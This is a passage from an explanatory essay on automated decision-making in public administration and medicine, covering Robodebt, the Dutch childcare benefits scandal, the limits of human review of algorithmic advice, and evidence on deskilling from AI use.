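She received A$500, so the calculation shows an overpayment of A$400 in each of 13 fortnights, and a debt of A$5,200. The arithmetic is correct, but she didn't actually earn A$1,000 a fortnight. The method works only for people whose earnings stay the same all year. Peter Whiteford, the policy scholar who analysed the scheme for the royal commission, pointed out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours. They are especially unlikely for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

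Acting on the yearly average by default made its inaccuracy much more harmful. According to the Australian legal magazine LSJ, the average could not legally prove what someone earned in a given fortnight, and the scheme shifted the burden of proof to recipients. Officials had seldom relied on averaging before the scheme. By Christmas 2016, it was sending out more than 20,000 notices a week, far more than staff could have produced by checking each case with an employer.

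Software therefore explains the speed and scale of Robodebt, but not the decision to start it or to keep it going. Averaging can be done on a pocket calculator, and the law already ruled out using it in this way. Schneider notes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that tribunals decided against averaging while the scheme was running. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and found that the government persisted with it until November 2019, despite heavy public criticism since the end of 2016.

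Some officials also hid what they knew. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that one official intentionally misled another department during work on the 2015 Cabinet submission that led to the scheme. The royal commission had referred six people for investigation, and the report found that two of them engaged in serious corrupt conduct and the other four did not.

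The scheme affected more than 440,000 people, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*. The government had hoped to recover A$1.7 billion. A settlement in September 2025 brought total redress to about A$2.4 billion, most of it debts the government cancelled or refunded.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax office wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay their childcare allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. The scandal brought down the government in January 2021. Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister, write in an opinion article that roughly 35,000 families were wrongly accused and more than 2,000 children were taken into state care. They blame a "self-learning system" that flagged dual nationality and foreign-sounding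 names.

The Dutch tax office used a learned model to score applications for the childcare allowance and sent those with the highest scores to officials for a manual check. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and that this was discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that these officials got no explanation of why an application had scored highly. These were failures in the choice of data and in the design of the check.

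The size of the debts came from the tax office's reading of the law, not from the model. Under that reading, parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs lost the entire allowance. For example, a mother whose childcare cost €11,000 and who received an allowance of €10,000 had to prove that she had paid the remaining €1,000. If she had receipts for only €800, the tax office would demand back the whole €10,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading until October 2019.

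Many families also came under suspicion for reasons unrelated to the model. A fraud team would investigate a childcare agency and stop payments to all the parents who used it. Officials then refused payment plans to parents they labelled grossly negligent. *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a parliamentary committee's report on the affair, criticised lawmakers, ministers, tax officials and judges.

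With a fairer model, the Dutch tax office would have checked different parents, fewer of them foreign nationals, but those it checked would still have faced the all-or-nothing rule. Much of the harm in the Netherlands came from a harsh reading of the law that judges had approved, whereas Australian officials could have prevented the harm there by obeying the law.

### Changing policy through software settings

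Designers can also shape decisions that people still make. In the United States, an examiner assessing a new claim for disability benefits must work through the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT), a series of screens with required fields. eCAT, which makes no predictions, takes the examiner through five legal questions in order, such as whether the claimant could still do her old job, and turns the answers into the official explanation that judges read if she appeals.

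Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, argues that an agency can change policy through the software its caseworkers use, without the public notice that American law normally requires for new rules. If caseworkers cannot enter a line of reasoning on the screen, it never reaches the record, and a court has no reason to ask why it is missing. His main example is eCAT 9.0, in which the Social Security Administration stopped examiners from using "rule 204.00" to settle a claim.

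This example is weaker than it looks because, at least under the current manual, eCAT enforces a written policy. The Social Security Administration has rules that match a claimant's age, education, work experience and physical capacity to a result, "disabled" or "not disabled". When a claimant fits one of these rules exactly, the rule normally settles the case. Rule 204.00 is different because it involves limitations that have nothing to do with strength, such as anxiety in crowds or poor eyesight. An examiner may use it as a guide but still has to judge whether enough jobs remain that the claimant could do. The agency's *Using the Medical-Vocational Guidelines* (2024), part of the manual for examiners, states this restriction plainly.

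Talbert's other example fits his argument better. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses a risk assessment tool to recommend whether to detain a person. The agency removed "release" from the tool's possible recommendations, and one study Talbert cites estimated that this halved the number of releases. The agency made the change by reconfiguring the software, without formal rulemaking.

Even when a tool only enforces existing policy, outcomes may change. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Effects of the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (2011) examined 500 claims from 2010, when some offices did not yet have eCAT or did not use it for every claim. Examiners approved 39.1% of claims with eCAT and 50.0% without it. The auditors found 11 instances in which an examiner without eCAT had failed to address a relevant policy question, and none among examiners who used it.

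Nobody had assigned claims to eCAT at random, so the two groups may have differed in ways that the auditors did not measure. The auditors also did not check which decisions were correct. The lower approval rate could mean that eCAT stopped examiners from approving weak claims or that it led them to reject good ones. In a separate sample of appeals, judges approved 73.4% of the claims that had gone through eCAT and 65.1% of the others. This difference is consistent with examiners rejecting too many good claims when they used eCAT, but it is small enough to be due to chance, and better paperwork may have helped judges see a claim's merits.

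Arkansas made a much larger change when an algorithm replaced nurses in assessing how much home care disabled people needed. Some people with cerebral palsy or quadriplegia lost 20–50% of their care, according to Ramos and Stojmenova Duh. In 2018 a judge ruled against the state because it had adopted the algorithm without proper public notice, the same objection Talbert raises.

### What caseworkers keep

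Bovens and Zouridis's account suggests that caseworkers lose discretion as designers gain it. The evidence is more mixed, partly because someone often still has to enter the facts into the system. An inspector who sees a dirty kitchen floor can record a hygiene violation or a spill that the cook was about to mop up, and the software will treat the two very differently.

In *Automation and discretion*, de Boer and Raaphorst (2021) tested whether software makes officials feel less free. They surveyed 549 inspectors at the Dutch food and product safety authority, who visit places such as restaurants, farms and slaughterhouses. Of these, 82 used a new system called INSPECT, which produced a verdict from the observations they entered. They needed a supervisor's permission to depart from the verdict.

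INSPECT users reported slightly less discretion, but using the system accounted for only about 1% of the variation between inspectors. After the researchers controlled for each inspector's inclination to obey rules, the result was not statistically significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.07). Users applied rules more strictly, as the researchers had expected. Unexpectedly, they also seemed to take more account of the views of others, such as colleagues. They were no less willing to explain the rules to a business owner or consider her circumstances.

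The survey is weak evidence either way. It relied on inspectors' descriptions of their own behaviour and measured discretion with a single question, whether the authority's intervention policy felt like a harness. An inspector might find the policy restrictive whatever software she used. The system was also new, and the government abandoned it a few months later because of its cost and poor management. Still, if INSPECT had taken away most of its users' discretion, even a crude question should have revealed more sign of it.

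Other studies also find that the effect depends on the work. *Digital discretion* by Ranerup et al. cites research on a Norwegian court where technology had little influence on officials' discretion, partly because the cases were socially complex. Busch and Henriksen's paper, also titled *Digital discretion*, reviewed 44 articles and concluded that using software to replace or guide officials' judgement can strengthen ethical and democratic values but weaken professional and relational ones. For example, a student benefits when she no longer loses part of her grant because she can sew, but the official who used to phone to ask how she was doing no longer calls.

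Where caseworkers do keep discretion, it may become harder to see. Zouridis and colleagues describe a 2007 study by Frank Jorna and Pieter Wagenaar, who found that staff in two automated Dutch agencies still interpreted rules and made choices. But reports and management statistics had replaced conversations about cases between supervisors, lawyers and caseworkers. Staff now make their exceptions when they enter the facts, so a supervisor who once asked why a student with a car got a grant sees a table in which every decision follows the rules.

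## How people review a machine's advice

Staff who no longer make decisions may still have to approve the ones that software proposes. Many governments treat this review as their main protection against a bad system. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) collected 41 laws, bills, official guides and other documents that call for human review in some form, and noted that policymakers rarely cite evidence that it works. Researchers have since tested it with doctors, judges and civil servants, and the results are mixed.

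### When a second look helps

Suppose that a system answers a yes-or-no question and is right with probability *a*. A reviewer sees every answer. She overturns a right answer with probability *f* and a wrong one with probability *r*. The final decision is then right with probability

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

Suppose a system is right about 900 of 1,000 claims in the benefits office. A reviewer who overturns 5% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones corrects 30 mistakes and makes 45 new ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 88.5%. If she instead overturns half of the wrong answers, she corrects 50 mistakes and still makes 45, so accuracy rises to 90.5%, a net gain of five correct decisions from reading 1,000 files.

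Review improves accuracy only when

*r*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

For a system that is 90% accurate, the right-hand side is 9. The reviewer must therefore be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one, and this becomes harder as the system improves:

| Accuracy of the system | Share of wrong answers the reviewer must overturn to break even, if she also overturns 5% of right ones |
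|---|---|
| 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 45% |
| 95% | 95% |
| 97% | More than 100%, which is impossible |

If the vendor improves the model, a reviewer who was useful last year can do harm this year, even if she works the same way.

Like any accuracy figure, the formula counts all mistakes equally. An office may reasonably accept the lower accuracy if the 30 mistakes she corrects would have left honest families without rent money and the 45 she adds only delay a few fraud inquiries.

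### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite having evidence that should raise doubt. Researchers first described it in aviation. A pilot who overlooks a failing engine because no alarm sounded makes an error of omission, and a pilot who shuts down a healthy engine because of a false alarm makes an error of commission.

Wrong advice from a machine can greatly reduce a reviewer's accuracy. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, rating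 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects doctors from a chatbot's errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, they report a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors got unaltered recommendations, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

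Assessors scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Doctors with unaltered advice put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the others.

These averages understate how much wrong advice harms diagnosis, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the second group put the correct diagnosis first in only about 62% of the cases with errors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot. Some doctors may therefore not have seen the errors, and the effect on those who consulted it was probably larger.

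But 62% is far from blind acceptance, and an adviser that is wrong half the time is a harsh test. The trial also had no group working without a chatbot, so we can't tell whether the doctors would have done better alone.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the same team (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy. They gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval: 1.4 to 13.9).

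The researchers set the traffic light's colour by averaging ratings from three other language models. This gave doctors in the treatment group better information, so the result doesn't show that the light made them think harder. A model may easily detect an error that a researcher planted in another model's answer, but it is less likely to detect one that it would have made itself. The light would then be green when the doctor most needed a warning. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so nobody can tell which of them helped.

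### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, which is reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it is more accurate than the alternative. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term in 2015. In their experiments, people who had seen a forecasting model make mistakes were less willing to use it, even if they had also seen it outperform a human. Aversion raises *f*, the share of the algorithm's right answers that a reviewer overturns.

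Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, tested whether doctors react differently to results from AI and from a conventional test. They studied 372 Danish primary care doctors from more than a fifth of the country's clinics. The doctors read about invented patients who might have a urinary tract infection, and made a diagnosis and a treatment decision for each. They then saw a test result and answered again. The researchers randomly assigned each doctor to see results from either a dipstick, a strip that changes colour in urine, or a hypothetical AI tool that analysed patient data. They told the doctors how accurate the test was and made both sources equally accurate, so doctors who cared only about accuracy would have reacted to both in the same way.

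The doctors changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI, and about a third of them largely ignored it. According to administrative records, these doctors worked in clinics that used less technology but otherwise treated patients much as their colleagues did.

The doctors distrusted the AI's negative results more than its positive ones. A dipstick is better at ruling out an infection than at confirming one. According to figures that Huang and colleagues cite, one common strip detects 81% of infections but also comes up positive for 42% of patients without one. If a patient's chance of infection is 50% before the test, a positive result raises it to 66% and a negative result lowers it to 25%. Doctors allowed for this difference when the result came from a dipstick. When it came from the AI, they reacted about correctly to positive results but too weakly to negative ones, and they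 were more likely to prescribe antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

Some caution about a new tool is sensible, since a doctor has seen hundreds of dipstick results turn out right or wrong but has only the researchers' word for the AI's accuracy. But general caution would have weakened the response to positive results too. Huang and colleagues think that doctors learn how to interpret each test separately. If so, training on the particular tool might help more than lectures about AI.

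Doctors in the experiment also counted evidence twice. When they saw a dipstick result next to an AI prediction that already took it into account, they reacted almost as if the two were independent, although the researchers had told them otherwise. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found the same mistake among professional radiologists, who also gave the AI's predictions too little weight. Background information about the patient improved the radiologists' performance on average, but access to the predictions did not. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by AI.

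Doctors may also have a professional reason to ignore a good tool. Medical Economics (2025) describes an experiment in which clinicians rated a colleague's skill and competence lower the more visibly the colleague relied on AI. A doctor who used AI only to verify her own conclusion was rated higher than one who relied on it primarily, but lower than one who did not use it.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

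A reviewer may also accept or reject advice depending on whom it concerns, which researchers call selective adherence. A school official might accept a forecast that a teacher from an ethnic minority will perform poorly, but question the same forecast about a teacher from the majority. The decisions would then be unequal even if the system treated both teachers equally.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for selective adherence and automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teachers. Some participants believed that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert in either the first experiment, with 605 people, or the second, with 904. The second experiment also varied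 the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of low performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

Selective adherence did not appear in the third experiment, which tested 1,345 civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, which had recently become notorious, had made Dutch officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible but hard to check, because the civil servants may also have had different training from the earlier participants, or guessed what the researchers were testing. The evidence for selective adherence among officials is therefore weaker than summaries of this research often suggest.

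Green cites several studies of real American court cases in which judges made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score. Selective adherence would produce this pattern, although judges also see facts that the score leaves out.

### People, machines and both together

Some of these mistakes make people too trusting and others too sceptical, so only measuring the final decisions can show whether a person and a machine do better together. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. Vaccaro and colleagues expressed the differences in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scales.

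People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large gain, but they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. If the law requires a person to decide, an agency can only choose whether to give its staff the tool, and the first figure is encouraging. The second figure is relevant to an agency that could let the system decide by itself.

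The results also depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both, by an average of 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person made results worse than the AI's own by 0.54. One team found both patterns using the same experimental design and an AI that was 73% accurate in each task. People correctly identified 55% of hotel reviews as real or fake on their own and 69% with the AI's help, which was still below the AI's 73%. They classified 81% of bird pictures correctly on their own and 90% with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

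Explaining the AI's answers made no significant difference on average, and neither did showing the AI's confidence level. This weakens the case for policies that rely on explanations to make review effective. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance, and they produced too few results to settle whether that works better.

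A trial with a large language model fits the pattern. For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 50 doctors access to a model while they worked through written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors with the model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only the usual resources. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Newer models outperform people at more tasks than the systems in these experiments did, so a human reviewer would probably make the result less accurate in more tasks now.

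### Judges and child-welfare screeners

Virginia gives judges a risk score when they sentence people for certain felonies. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), found that the scores led judges to give longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores. But they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

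Part of the reason was defendants' age. Young people reoffend more, so the tool rates them as risky, while judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. If reoffending is the only measure of success, a judge who is lenient with a high-risk 19-year-old has wrongly overruled the tool. But she may know the risk and think that a teenager deserves less blame. Research that counts every departure from a score as an error will therefore make judges look worse at prediction than they are.

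Bail decisions allow a cleaner test, because the judge's task is closer to pure prediction. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. Random overrides reduce accuracy when the advice is good. A reviewer who overturned one answer in ten at random would lower a system's accuracy from 90% to 82%.

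The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to striking events. If a court abolished overrides, most judges' decisions would improve, but the best judges' decisions would get worse. The court could instead measure each judge's record and give more freedom to those whose overrides help, though judges might reasonably see that as a threat to their independence.

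Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges received a pretrial risk score in some cases but not others. *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (2023) reports preliminary results that the score had little overall effect on judges' decisions or defendants' later behaviour. A later analysis of the trial, by a team that included Imai, found that replacing the judge with the score would have made decisions less accurate. The New York bail simulation suggested the opposite, but the Wisconsin score is a simple points system and much less flexible than the New York model.

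Police officers seem more likely to trust a system too much. Green describes research on live facial recognition in London, where officers judged the computer's matches correct about three times as often as they were.

The best evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there answer calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. A tool gives them a score for the likelihood that the authorities will remove the child from the home within two years. A technical fault caused the tool to show the wrong score in some cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, found that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

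These screeners had the caller's account and could look at the family's records themselves, so a faulty score might conflict with that information. An error in the tool's design could be much harder to notice. If a tool scores poor families too high because they appear more often in public records, the same records would seem to confirm the score.

### Why experiments and real decisions differ

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis have used fixed written cases. In such trials, the doctor and the model read much the same text. At work, a reviewer may know things that the system does not, as the Allegheny screeners and the best bail judges did, and this helps her find its mistakes. But she may also overturn good advice because of a defendant's scowl or the memory of last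 month's terrible case.

Errors are also far more common in experiments than in routine work. Researchers plant them in a third or half of the cases because they would otherwise need thousands of cases to observe enough mistakes. In an office, a reviewer may see 50 sound recommendations for every bad one and gradually stop checking. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports that in his own research, systems that gave direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time, and people who had come to rely on them later missed even obvious errors. A one-hour experiment may therefore underestimate automation bias in routine work, but it may also underestimate what staff can learn about a tool's weaknesses over several years.

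Finally, a mistake in an experiment harms nobody. Real consequences could make a doctor more careful, or they could make her follow the machine because it gives her an excuse, as the bail judges in Albright's study may have done. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real consultations, in which a classifier could barely distinguish clinical notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not. The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the AI's text. But the notes would also look alike if the doctors had ignored the chatbot, or if it had suggested what they would have written anyway. The comparison also does not show whether the doctors would have caught a serious error.

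### Can review excuse a bad system?

Green's main objection is that requiring human review makes it easier for governments to adopt systems they should reject. An agency can promote a tool as more objective than its staff, and answer critics by pointing to the staff who check it. Austria's public employment service praised the precision of an algorithm that helped determine what support job seekers received, but also called it a mere "second opinion". When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who approved the output, though she did not choose the system and could not change it.

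In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, 960 of every 1,000 matches would be wrong. An officer who kept all 40 correct matches and rejected nine in ten of the wrong ones would still approve 96 wrong matches. Most of the people she treated as suspects would be innocent, even though she was far more careful than the reviewers in most of these experiments.

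Green also finds it contradictory that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff, then ask the same staff to find the algorithms' mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction. He would require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and to show evidence that the planned form of review works. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved that justification.

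The usual reply is that Green's evidence comes mostly from review under poor conditions, and that reviewers do better with enough time, independent information and real authority to refuse. Spatola similarly argues that agencies should test whether staff can still detect failures after long exposure to a system, and ensure that staff can override it in practice as well as on paper. Green accepts that better design may help. In some experiments, people made better use of an algorithm when they had to record their own answer before seeing its advice.

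Independent information has the strongest support of the three conditions. A reviewer who reads the same file as the machine can help only by judging it better, but one who phones the landlord may learn something the machine could not have known. She also needs to know which evidence the system has already used, or she will count some of it twice, as the Danish doctors did. The case for giving reviewers authority is reasonable but less certain. The Allegheny screeners rejected faulty scores even though they needed approval to do so, while most bail judges had full authority and used it badly.

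Reviewers need time, but time alone is not enough. The doctors in Qazi's first trial had more than 12 minutes per case, longer than many GP appointments, and wrong advice still misled them. But an investigator with 120 claims to clear by evening cannot use independent information or authority, because she has no time to open the files.

An office can measure how well its reviewers perform by slipping files with deliberately wrong advice into the normal workload and counting how many they catch. Airport security services do much the same when they insert images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans. With 200 such files, the office could estimate *r* to within about seven percentage points. To estimate *f*, it would also need a sample of files with advice it knows to be right. It would also need a way to stop any planted error from reaching a real household. The test would cover only the kinds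 of error the office thought to plant.

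## How skills weaken when machines do the deciding

Deskilling is the loss of an ability, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the work that would exercise it. A reviewer who catches half of a system's errors this year may catch fewer next year, even if the system and her workload stay the same. In an office that relies on human review, the skill most at risk may be the one reviewers need to catch those errors.

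### The operator who has to take over

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes this problem among people who supervise automated industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators, who monitor the controls and take over when they fail. The operators therefore have to handle the hardest cases with the least practice. Bainbridge observed that even experienced operators may have lost their skill after a period of only monitoring. She also pointed out that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had learned by running a plant by hand, which their successors would never do. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely step in.

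The same thing could happen in the imaginary benefits office. Suppose software starts writing the assessment of each claim, and an investigator only approves it. She used to phone employers herself and find out weeks later whether her suspicions were right. Now she makes fewer judgements of her own, so she gets less feedback on them. After a year or two, she is less sure what a forged tenancy agreement looks like, and she mistakes some of the system's errors for ordinary claims. Since she finds fewer errors, she thinks the system is more reliable than it is and checks it less.

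A small loss of skill can make a reviewer's work worthless. The reviewer in an earlier example overturned half of the system's 100 wrong answers, so she corrected 50 mistakes and made 45. If lack of practice lowers that share to 40%, she corrects 40 and still makes 45, and the office would do better without her. Its daily figures would not show the change, because nobody knows which of the approved answers were wrong. A more accurate system also gives her fewer errors to learn from, only 10 in every 1,000 files at 99% accuracy.

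In *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025) use "deskilling" only for the loss of skills that people already have. They use "upskilling inhibition" when trainees never acquire a skill because the machine does the tasks that would have taught it. An investigator with 15 years of experience making phone calls can probably recover her skill with some practice, but a colleague who joined after the software arrived never learned it. Researchers can detect a lost skill by testing the same person before and after she starts using the machine, but to detect a skill that never formed, they have to compare her with somebody who learned without it.

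One of the clearest examples of skill loss over many years involves an automated accounting system without AI. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study, by Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team, of accountants who had used the system for more than a decade. When the accountants lost access to it, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### Colonoscopies in Poland and Norway

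The best-known evidence that AI weakens professionals' skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done at least 2,000 colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the three months before the centres introduced an AI tool that highlights suspicious growths, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4%. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they did without the tool, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for this fall of six percentage points is about 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

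The study was observational, though some reviews call it randomised, perhaps because the centres belonged to a trial that randomly chose the dates when doctors could use the tool. The six-point fall comes from comparing two periods, and anything else that changed between the autumn of 2021 and the following winter could have contributed to it. The winter patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The doctors also did more procedures in total, and some experts think fatigue contributed, according to *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* (Harvey, 2025).

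Harvey also reports that the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of colonoscopies when the tool was on. This is odd because such tools usually raise detection, in one randomised trial from 40.4% to 54.8%. If the Polish doctors had kept their skills and nothing else had changed, detection with AI should have been above the original 28.4%. Both figures would be low if the patients were different, if the doctors were tired, or if the doctors had lost skill and the tool only partly made up for it.

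Even if the tool was responsible, three months is a short time to lose an ability built up over 2,000 procedures. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the doctors could still find adenomas but were not looking as hard, and the problem might be quick to reverse, though a missed adenoma poses the same risk to the patient either way.

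A Norwegian trial that ran from November 2021 to June 2025 found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The Norwegian team counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth, whether or not it is an adenoma) of 5 mm or more:

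| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The tool helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after using the tool than before. They had expected the gains to last, so the result also counts against the hope that doctors learn from watching the tool.

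The Norwegian study also has weaknesses. All the doctors went through the phases in the same order, and three of the inexperienced ones did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Trainees also improve with ordinary practice, which could have hidden some harm from the tool. Counting only polyps of 5 mm or more leaves out the smallest growths, which AI also helps doctors find. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. Together, the two studies leave it uncertain whether a few months with AI weakens an experienced doctor's skill.

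### Learning with an assistant

The evidence is stronger for people still learning a skill, because researchers have run randomised trials. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software engineers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. One task was to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran. Half of the engineers had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write the full correct code on request. All of them then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

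Engineers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points.) The effect was fairly large, at 0.74 standard deviations (*p* = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions, which asked engineers to find and explain faults in code, a skill that anyone supervising AI-written code needs. Engineers without AI had more practice at this because they had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

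More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic describes them as mostly junior. The trial therefore tested how people learn a new tool, not how beginners learn to program. Participants took the quiz minutes after the tasks, so the trial did not measure whether the gap would have lasted a week. Shen and Tamkin had also told everyone to work as fast as possible, which discourages learning, although many employers do the same.

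In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report three trials with 1,222 participants in total. Participants worked through fraction problems or reading-comprehension questions, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar that would give them the answer on request, and others without it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three additional questions, which they could answer or skip.

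| Trial | People analysed | Correct answers, AI group v control | Effect size | Skipped questions, AI group v control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% v 74% | 0.45 | 20% v 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% v 77% | 0.20 | 10% v 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% v 89% | 0.42 | 8% v 1% |

The first trial exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but participants with the AI could pass this test without being able to do fractions. The researchers excluded six people from the AI group and 43 from the control group, which left fewer weak participants in the control group. In the second trial, they tested everyone before the AI was available and used those results to decide whom to exclude. The gap in correct answers shrank to six points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically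 significant.

Fifteen minutes with a chatbot probably did not make adults forget how to do fractions. The control group had just practised on 11 problems, while many people in the AI group had only copied answers. Some may also have lost interest when the help disappeared, since their pay did not depend on correct answers. These effects could matter a great deal if they build up over years of use, but Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and could not say how long the effects last.

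A school trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), summarised in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), is more worrying because it involved pupils who were learning mathematics. Roughly 1,000 high-school students practised with or without unrestricted access to GPT-4. Access raised practice results by 48%, but the students who had it did 17% worse than the control group in a later exam without AI. A teacher who saw only the practice results would have thought the chatbot was helping.

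### Delegation in private life

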